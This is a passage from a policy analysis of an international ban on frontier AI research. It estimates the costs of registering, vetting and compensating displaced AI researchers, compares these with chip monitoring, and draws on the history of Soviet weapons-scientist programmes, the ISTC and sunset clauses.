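The need for movement controls would depend heavily on which countries joined the ban. If one country acted alone, researchers could go to many others, and keeping them at home would not stop foreign companies that already had capable staff. If the United States and China acted together, the remaining risk would come from a few states with money and chips, and limits on working for laboratories there would address most of it. If nearly every country joined, emigrants would face the same prohibition on arrival, and governments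 could rely on extradition and shared employment records instead of closing their borders.

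## What the measures would cost

How much a government would spend on AI researchers depends mostly on how many people it covers and how many of them it pays. The cost for one year is roughly:

annual cost = people covered × (share displaced × payment per displaced person + checking cost per person) + fixed administration

The people covered are everyone on the registry, and the share displaced is the fraction who lose their work because of the ban. The payment is what the government spends on each displaced person in a year, as a salary, a grant or compensation. The checking cost applies to everyone on the registry, including people whose work is legal. Fixed administration means the offices, computer systems and lawyers the agency needs regardless of how many people are registered. Movement controls have no separate term because limits on foreign employment would rely on largely the same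 checks.

As a first attempt, suppose that the ban displaces everyone covered, and ignore checking and administration.

| People covered | Payment each | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 frontier staff | $500,000 | $2.5 billion |
| 70,000 conference-level researchers | $200,000 | $14 billion |
| 300,000 ML practitioners | $100,000 | $30 billion |

A long list looks extremely expensive on these figures, mainly because the calculation includes paying 300,000 people to stop doing work that would still be legal for most of them.

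### Paying only the people who lose their work

A ban would displace roughly the same people however many names were on the registry. The budget below assumes 15,000 displaced people, the midpoint of a rough range of 10,000 to 20,000. If 4,000 of them come from the 5,000 frontier staff on the shortest list, and both longer lists include all 15,000, the ban would displace 80 per cent of the people on the shortest list, 21 per cent of those on the middle one and 5 per cent of those on the longest.

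Paying each of the 4,000 frontier staff $450,000, which matches what Anthropic spends per employee each year excluding shares, would cost $1.8 billion. Paying each of the other 11,000 people $200,000, a generous estimate of what an ordinary ML practitioner costs an employer, would cost $2.2 billion. The total would be $4 billion, or about $267,000 per person on average. The shortest list would cost less only because it leaves out those 11,000 people, who would also have lost their work.

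The ISTC spent far less, at $11,600 per participant. At that rate, a programme for 300,000 people would cost about $3.5 billion over its whole life, less than one year's payments to 15,000 displaced AI researchers. The National Academies put the total for ISTC projects up to 2012 at $860 million, or about $48 million a year. The ISTC could pay so many people because it paid Russian wages during an economic collapse.

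### What it costs to check someone

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency publishes its prices for vetting people (DCSA, 2025). It charges civilian agencies $5,890 for the full background investigation for a top-secret clearance and $455 for the simpler one for a secret clearance. Automated monitoring of the person's records afterwards costs $83.40 a year. An in-depth interview costs $1,139, plus a $90 processing fee. An AI agency that bought a full investigation every five years, plus monitoring and an interview every year, would pay about $2,500 per person annually ($5,890 ÷ 5 + $83 + $1,229).

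That estimate is probably too low. Security investigators look for things like debts, foreign contacts and dishonesty. An AI agency would also need interviewers who could tell whether someone's account of their research made sense. Few people can do this, and some of them would be on the registry themselves.

The Dutch government recently planned a similar measure for universities, which would have screened researchers and master's students in 115 sensitive fields, including generative AI, according to DutchNews' *Universities warn student screening will hurt their reputation* (2025). Internetconsultatie.nl's *Beleidskompasformulier voor internetconsultatie*, the official assessment of the bill, estimated 8,000 screenings a year at an average of €1,500 each, after €7.9 million in start-up costs. Universities would also have had to separate about 640 high-risk units, such as research groups,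 from the rest of their buildings or networks. Cursor's *Netherlands at risk of becoming administrative country* reported that the ministry expected this and related work to cost universities €32 million at the start and €8.1 million a year. With the one-off sums spread over five years, all these costs together would have come to about €3,500 per screening, more than twice the €1,500 estimate.

The government dropped the plan in June 2026. According to DutchNews' *Plan to screen students working with “sensitive tech” scrapped* (2026), the education minister told parliament that the system could not handle 8,000 people a year, that long waits might drive researchers to other countries, and that costs would be higher than expected. The universities had expected 20,000 screenings a year, most of them between May and September. An AI registry of 70,000 people with annual interviews would need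 almost nine times as many checks as the 8,000 the minister said the Dutch system could not handle. Several countries would share the work, but finding enough qualified staff might still be harder than finding the money.

International inspection is even more expensive. The International Atomic Energy Agency budgeted €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026 (*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). Its inspectors spent just over 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Dividing the 2026 budget by the 2023 days gives about €12,200 per day on site, or $14,000 at $1.15 to the euro. Most of that pays for the laboratories, instruments and analysts behind each visit, but inspectors checking AI researchers would need similar support.

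The IAEA also spends €94.6 million a year on policy, management and administration, so $100 million is a reasonable guess for the fixed costs of an AI agency. The full budget, with checks at $2,500 per person, is then:

| | 5,000 frontier staff | 70,000 researchers | 300,000 practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| People displaced | 4,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Average payment | $450,000 | $267,000 | $267,000 |
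| Payments | $1,800 million | $4,000 million | $4,000 million |
| Checking | $13 million | $175 million | $750 million |
| Fixed administration | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| **Total per year** | **$1.9 billion** | **$4.3 billion** | **$4.9 billion** |

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for the two longer lists.

| Change | 70,000 researchers | 300,000 practitioners |
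|---|---|---|
| None | $4.3 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 10,000 people displaced | $2.9 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 20,000 people displaced | $5.6 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Everyone on the list displaced | $19 billion | $81 billion |
| Four in five displaced people need no payment | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Frontier staff receive their full former pay, including shares | $7.7 billion | $8.3 billion |
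| A day of IAEA-style inspection per person each year | $5.1 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Fixed administration of $500 million | $4.7 billion | $5.3 billion |

The share of researchers displaced can change the total cost more than any other factor. It is unlikely to reach 100 per cent, but it depends partly on how the international body defines restricted research. If a broad definition put another 15,000 people out of work, paying them the same average amount would add $4 billion a year, more than five times the cost of checking everyone on the longest list.

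A government has more control over whom it pays. If most displaced researchers found good jobs themselves and the government paid only the rest, it could cut the total by about two-thirds or more. Checking affects the total much less, except with the longest list, where one day of IAEA-style inspection per person would cost $4.2 billion a year, slightly more than all the payments.

### Compared with AI investment and chip monitoring

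All but the most extreme of these totals are small compared with what companies spend on AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, or about $2.3 billion a day, though not all of it on AI. The $4.9 billion budget for the longest list equals about two days of that spending. A ban would stop much of this investment, and the resulting losses to shareholders, builders and chipmakers would probably far exceed whatever governments spent on researchers.

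Monitoring chips is a more useful comparison, because it would compete for the same public money. The US Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (May 2026) estimated the cost of a bill that would require exporters of AI chips to add security measures, possibly including location trackers. It estimated that the government would need ten more staff, at an average of $240,000 each, and would spend $12 million by 2031. This is very cheap, but it covers only the officials who would write the rules, process licences and report to Congress, not what exporters would pay for the trackers. Trackers also cannot show what a chip is computing.

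Checking what chips compute takes more work. In one method described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors repeat some of a data centre's declared work on their own secure chips and use power meters to estimate the site's total computing. If the declared work accounts for much less than that total, some computing went unreported. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the equipment for measuring power use and communication between chips as somewhat expensive, and estimates that producing enough of it would take months to years.

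Neither paper gives a total, but we can estimate one roughly. Two resident inspectors at each of 1,000 data centres would cost $480 million a year, using CBO's figure of $240,000 per inspector. A million H100 chips cost about $31 billion at the price Scher and colleagues use, so equipment that added 1 per cent to that would cost another $310 million per million chips.

Extending the registry from 70,000 people to 300,000 would cost $575 million a year in checks. The same money would employ about 2,400 inspectors, enough for two at each of 1,200 data centres. The inspectors look like the better purchase because they would watch equipment that a prohibited training run needs, while the additional checks would mostly confirm that people were still in legal jobs.

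The case is different for the 5,000 frontier staff, whose checks would cost only $13 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps by testing randomly chosen chips for tampering. That would save money but miss experiments on small clusters, where about half of the innovations in two leading models could have started. Checking frontier staff, the people most able to run such experiments, is a cheap way to cover part of that gap.

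Chip monitoring could also become expensive if remote monitoring weren't secure at the start. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would then have to stay on site, or owners would have to switch the chips off, until it was. If a million H100s last five years, leaving them idle for one year wastes about $6 billion, more than the whole budget for researchers.

### Costs that no budget records

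Checks would also take up researchers' time, which the agency would not pay for. Suppose that forms, interviews and waiting took each of 300,000 practitioners two working days a year. If each practitioner cost an employer $200,000 for 220 days' work, employers would lose about $545 million a year, almost three-quarters of what the agency would spend on the checks.

People would probably cause a larger loss by avoiding research that the ban allows. A researcher trying to make a medical model cheaper to train may not know until the work is finished whether the saving is large enough, or general enough, to fall under the ban. A university lawyer who faces a severe penalty for wrongly approving a project, but none for wrongly refusing one, will usually refuse. If such caution stopped 2 per cent of the practitioners' work, the lost labour would be worth $1.2 billion a year. The loss to patients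 from a delayed drug could be much greater.

Teachers and journals would face the same uncertainty, because the ban would cover them too. Efficient training is normally taught in machine-learning courses, and a lecturer could easily drop the topic rather than ask for a ruling. Such limits may last a long time, as they did in cryptography. Scher and colleagues point out that US arms-export rules restricted private development and use of cryptographic techniques until 1996. Under a separate 1951 law, the government can forbid inventors to disclose or even use their own inventions, and it has issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography. Scher and colleagues cite both laws as tools that an AI ban could use. But encryption now protects online banking and ordinary messages, so both laws are also examples of how security rules can hold back useful technology.

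Narrower rules would do less damage. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA that contained toxin genes. A biologist could tell fairly easily whether a planned experiment was one of them. The international body could also name the AI methods it bans, but people running a secret project could use a precise public list to learn which methods were worth trying. The body could avoid some of that risk by answering researchers' questions quickly and confidentially, but it would need expert staff to do so.

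Some of the burden would fall on people who pose no risk. The Dutch screening plan would have covered the equivalent of 40 per cent of new researchers in science and technology, according to Ad Valvas, the newspaper of VU Amsterdam. KNAW, the Dutch academy of sciences, said screening such large groups was too imprecise and virtually impossible to carry out. The minister first wanted to screen only people from outside the EU, but included everyone because of the risk of discrimination. An AI registry would face the same problem. Singling out Chinese or Iranian researchers would be unfair and would miss most people with frontier experience, but treating everyone equally would mean checking many more people.

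Officials would also have little financial reason to avoid false alarms. If a warning system wrongly flagged 3,000 people on the longest list, fully investigating all of them would cost less than $18 million, under half a per cent of the total budget. But the people investigated might face months of suspicion or lose their jobs.

### Who would pay

The ISTC's funders were rich foreign countries that paid scientists whose own government could not. Under an AI ban, each country would usually pay its own researchers. The United States would pay people who used to work for OpenAI, and China would pay people who used to work for DeepSeek. Neither would need a foreign government's consent to reach its researchers, whereas the ISTC needed Russia's. But American taxpayers would be giving $450,000 a year to some of the best-paid people in the country, and many would object.

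Governments could ask the AI industry to pay instead. A 1 per cent levy on the four companies' 2026 capital spending would raise about $7.3 billion, more than the annual budget for any of the three lists. If a ban cut that spending by three-quarters, the levy would raise only $1.8 billion a year. It would therefore work best if governments began collecting it during the negotiations and saved the money. Companies would probably oppose a tax that paid for closing their own research.

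Governments might also leave universities to pay part of the cost. The Dutch ministry planned to make the screenings free but provide no money for the related work, which the chair of the universities' association called outrageous. After dropping the plan, the government gave universities an extra €80 million over five years for their own precautions against espionage. This is €16 million a year, compared with €12 million for 8,000 screenings at the official price. Universities know their own laboratories better than a central agency does, so paying them to control access could also be sensible under an AI ban.

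International inspectors would need shared funding, which can be unreliable. Member states still owed the IAEA €124.2 million of their regular contributions for 2025, nearly a third of the total, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Researchers' pay should therefore come from national budgets. Inspectors could postpone some visits if they ran short of money for a few months, but thousands of former frontier staff who went unpaid for that long would be in much the same position as the Russian scientists the ISTC was set up to help.

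The 1990s arrangement would still suit a country with a few skilled researchers and little money. Supporting 100 people there at $200,000 each would cost the United States and China a combined $20 million a year. The host government would probably want a say in who received the money.

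## Keeping the measures going, and ending them

Governments would have to pay for these measures every year until the ban ended, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The passage of time helped the programmes for Soviet weapons scientists, because the scientists grew old and Russia recovered. Under an AI ban, there would be new students every year, and the knowledge the ban was meant to contain might become easier to rediscover.

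### New people every year

According to GAO, the US Energy Department acknowledged in 2006 that the number of former Soviet weapons experts it needed to reach had fallen from about 60,000 in 1991 to about 35,000, or by nearly 4 per cent a year. Russia's foreign debt fell from about 96 per cent of GDP in 1999 to about 5 per cent in April 2007, and officials at most of the institutes GAO interviewed said staff were now paid regularly. One Ukrainian institute had just completed a $500,000 renovation, with a marble foyer and a collection of fine art.

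As long as the programmes were limited to people with Soviet experience, the number of eligible people could only fall. A representative at Los Alamos told GAO that the Energy Department should also engage "second-generation" scientists born in 1980 or later, who were 11 at most when the Soviet Union collapsed. The representative said this would help create opportunities for a third and fourth generation, and on that reasoning the programme could continue indefinitely.

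An AI registry could easily grow in the same way, because students would keep learning machine learning for medicine and industry. Suppose it starts with 30,000 people and loses 4 per cent of them each year, like the Soviet group.

| People added each year | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19,900 | 13,300 | 8,800 |
| 1,200 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
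| 3,000 | 45,100 | 55,100 | 61,800 |

A registry limited to people with frontier experience from before the ban would follow the top row. If it also added graduates in "adjacent areas", it could follow the bottom row, and would cost more each year while containing fewer people who had ever done restricted research.

The same graduate might also become more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues expect some progress that a research ban cannot stop, such as a new prompting method that makes an old model much better at an important task. Their draft therefore lets the international body test newly trained models and use the results to revise the computing thresholds. If the body had to lower the thresholds repeatedly, more ordinary work would come close to them.

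### Whether the skills would fade

A ban would at least stop most people from practising restricted research. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design stopped and nobody passed the tacit knowledge to a new generation, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been "uninvented". A country that wanted them back would have to go through something like the original process of invention.

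Part of their evidence is how badly good physicists underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct Los Alamos, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb, as MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, recounts. The laboratory ended up with around 3,000 technical staff. Copying was hard too. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

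The Soviet delay is an imperfect measure because the country also had to produce plutonium after a devastating war. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this kind of problem and several other limits to their argument. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible. Countries can buy machines and software for tasks that early designers did by hand, and the nuclear power industry teaches some of the skills. A crude device might need little specialised skill.

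Two cases test these limits. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras, and obtained relevant software, but still had no finished design by 1991. MacKenzie attributes this largely to a lack of skilled people. In the 1960s, however, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb from unclassified material, and they succeeded. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* explains that they could describe tests they wanted and have experienced bomb designers calculate the results. They also had to produce only a design, whereas much of the tacit knowledge is needed to build a working bomb.

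In AI, the argument works best for skill in managing very large training runs. Engineers learn from experience which warning signs matter when thousands of chips are working together, and few people could stay in practice under a ban. After ten years, a secret project might have to relearn much of this skill.

The argument is much weaker for the methods themselves. Soviet engineers had to build a bomb from Fuchs's description, whereas public training code already runs on suitable chips. AI researchers can often test a change within hours in a small training run, while weapons designers sometimes needed a nuclear explosion to check theirs. Many ML practitioners would keep using similar tools in legal jobs, and AI systems could supply some of the missing research skill. Skill decay would therefore probably delay a restarted project by months or a few years, rather than force it to reinvent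 the field.

Permitted work could reduce the delay further. After the United States stopped nuclear testing, its weapons laboratories used supercomputers and smaller experiments to recruit and train a new generation of scientists, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. Safety research and verification work could help recruit and train AI researchers in the same way.

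*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling the weapons complex's materials and institutions. MIRI's draft leaves much of the AI equivalent of that complex in place so that people can keep using existing models. Waiting for researchers to forget what they know is a poor substitute for dismantling the chips and their supply chain, which Scher and colleagues say a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

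### How Russia left the ISTC

The host state's wishes also changed over time. On 11 August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree to take Russia out of the ISTC within six months. Arms Control Wonk (2010) noted that he gave no explanation. Russia's ambassador in Washington, Sergei Kislyak, who had negotiated the centre's creation, later told an interviewer, "The mission has been accomplished." The Moscow Times reported that the government increasingly saw foreign aid as an embarrassing reminder of its past dependence, and that its security service had long worried about scientists revealing secrets.

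There was a commercial reason too. The atomic energy ministry that coordinated the ISTC's work in Russia had become Rosatom, a state company that competed with the funding states' nuclear industries. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* adds that Moscow believed most Soviet-era weapons scientists had died or retired by then. Russian scientists strongly supported the centre but no longer had the political influence to save it.

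The decree left 355 Russian projects, worth about $155 million, in doubt. Russia at first agreed to let projects go ahead if their funding predated the decree and Rosatom's export committee approved them, according to the ISTC's *Statement of the 52nd Governing Board*. In June 2011, after nine months of uncertainty, Russia agreed that every project with approved funding could finish. The Moscow office closed after 15 July 2015 and the headquarters moved to Astana, in Kazakhstan. The ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation* also records that papers about its work in Russia went to two Russian archives.

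Russia did something similar in October 2016, when it suspended a 2013 agreement with the United States on nuclear and energy research. It suspended the agreement rather than terminating it so that cooperation could resume later, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016).

A host state can therefore withdraw its consent when it no longer needs the money, and its scientists may be unable to prevent the withdrawal. This is a bigger problem for an AI ban than it was for the ISTC. Russia left after the worst danger had passed, but a government might stop foreign interviews with AI researchers just as it was starting a secret project. The United States and China would not depend on foreign grants, so they would need another reason to cooperate, such as continued access to AI chips.

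### Programmes without an exit

The funding states had trouble ending programmes too. The State Department, which supported the ISTC, used several criteria to decide when an institute should "graduate" from American help, including whether it paid salaries regularly and could attract other funding. It also paid for training and equipment to help some institutes sell their technology.

The Energy Department had no such criteria for its own programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, and told GAO in September 2007 that it did not need an exit strategy yet. The department was funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered to have graduated. One was the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. After it graduated in fiscal year 2003, the Energy Department funded six new projects there and at a related company. Officials argued that Russia's recovery was uneven and many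 institutes remained vulnerable. That may have been true, but without criteria nobody could tell which institutes still needed support.

The programme expanded to Iraq and Libya at the State Department's request instead of winding down. It also began supporting an American initiative to spread civilian nuclear power. A senior Energy Department official told GAO that the expansion was a way to keep the programme relevant.

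By May 2007 the department's programme had spent about $2.7 million on its work in Iraq, where projects included breeding salt-tolerant wheat. It had spent about $934,000 on Libya, but only about $24,000 of that was spent in the country. The other $910,000, or 97 per cent of the total, went to the department's own laboratories for management and oversight, although the law limited the laboratories to 35 per cent of the programme's funds. Libya had promised to keep paying its former weapons scientists, so the department focused on converting weapons facilities. That explains why the scientists received so little, but it also raises the question of why they needed a redirection programme.

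The Nuclear Cities Initiative ended more simply. It depended on an agreement between the United States and Russia, and it closed in September 2006 when that agreement expired without renewal. Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention had no such agreement, so nobody had to decide by a set date whether to continue it.

### What to settle before signing

MIRI's draft has no rules for leaving a registry, so an AI agreement would need to add them. The State Department's criteria are a useful model because they used facts officials could check. For an AI researcher, these could be the time since the person last did restricted research and whether their present job uses the same skills. If entries lasted three years, the agency could be limited to three renewals for someone who had moved to unrelated work. A limit matters because an agency can nearly always find a remaining risk. By 2007, for example,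 the Energy Department accepted that the threat of mass migration had subsided, but it still worried about "targeted recruitment".

Teaching is harder to regulate. Banning the teaching of published methods, as the draft does, would achieve little while the code is public. Restricting supervised practice on large training runs is more important. Governments could allow lectures on anything published before the ban and limit practical training to the people needed for verification and approved safety research. Those trainees would join the registry, and the limit on training would keep the number of new entries small.

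The draft's detailed rules for a country that withdraws concern equipment. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machinery. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China could install switches to shut down each other's clusters permanently. There is no comparable measure for researchers, who would keep their skills and could return to their old work the day after withdrawal. Other members could use the notice period to offer visas to researchers who did not want to return to that work. They should also immediately stop sharing personal records with the departing government.

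A major state could realistically withdraw. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States left in 2019 and Russia abandoned the limits in 2025. If either the United States or China left an AI agreement, the other would probably not keep its own researchers idle for long. The agreement should specify whether the restrictions on researchers would then end, continue or pass to a smaller coalition.

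Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the ban: a strong field of AI alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with years of success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. These are sensible aims, but governments could disagree for years about whether a consensus existed, so they would need to decide beforehand who would judge the evidence. They would also need some researchers with recent practical experience, so ending the ban safely would be harder if every relevant skill had faded.

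### Powers that could become permanent

A government that starts registering researchers in an emergency may never stop. Officials would get far more blame for ending controls too early than credit for ending them on time. Over decades, the harm could go well beyond lost privacy. If safe superintelligence could cure diseases and end poverty, a ban that nobody could lift would deny those benefits to every later generation. A government that decided what scientists could study might also silence the people best able to show that the danger had passed.

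Scher and colleagues reply that the race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, but that does not explain how the powers would end. Their draft agreement would last indefinitely. Members would review it every three years, but changing it would at first require the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules. By refusing consent, however, either government could keep the controls on researchers in every other member country, unless that country withdrew.

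A better reply is that the powers could expire by default, so that governments had to agree to keep them. This has a cost. Suppose that while the danger remains, each of the two governments has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to end the measures at a given review. Once the danger has passed, the chance rises to 70 per cent. If they decide independently, a single review has these chances of going wrong:

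| Rule | Measures end too early | Measures continue too long |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unless both agree to end them | 1% | 51% |
| End unless both agree to renew them | 19% | 9% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why one rule should not cover every measure. If measures expired by default and each review had a 19 per cent chance of ending them too early, the chance of that happening at some point in ten reviews, or 30 years, would be 88 per cent. Default expiry would therefore be reckless for the limits on chips and large training runs. It is more acceptable for registries and movement controls, because if those lapsed, the chip limits would remain and a government with good reasons could pass a new law.

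Expiry dates do not always end temporary powers. In the Patriot Act of 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020 after several renewals. Legislators could make renewal less automatic by requiring a separate vote each time and publishing how many violations the registry had helped to find. The law should also require the agency to delete its personal records when its powers expire, since a later government could otherwise restart the registry almost immediately.
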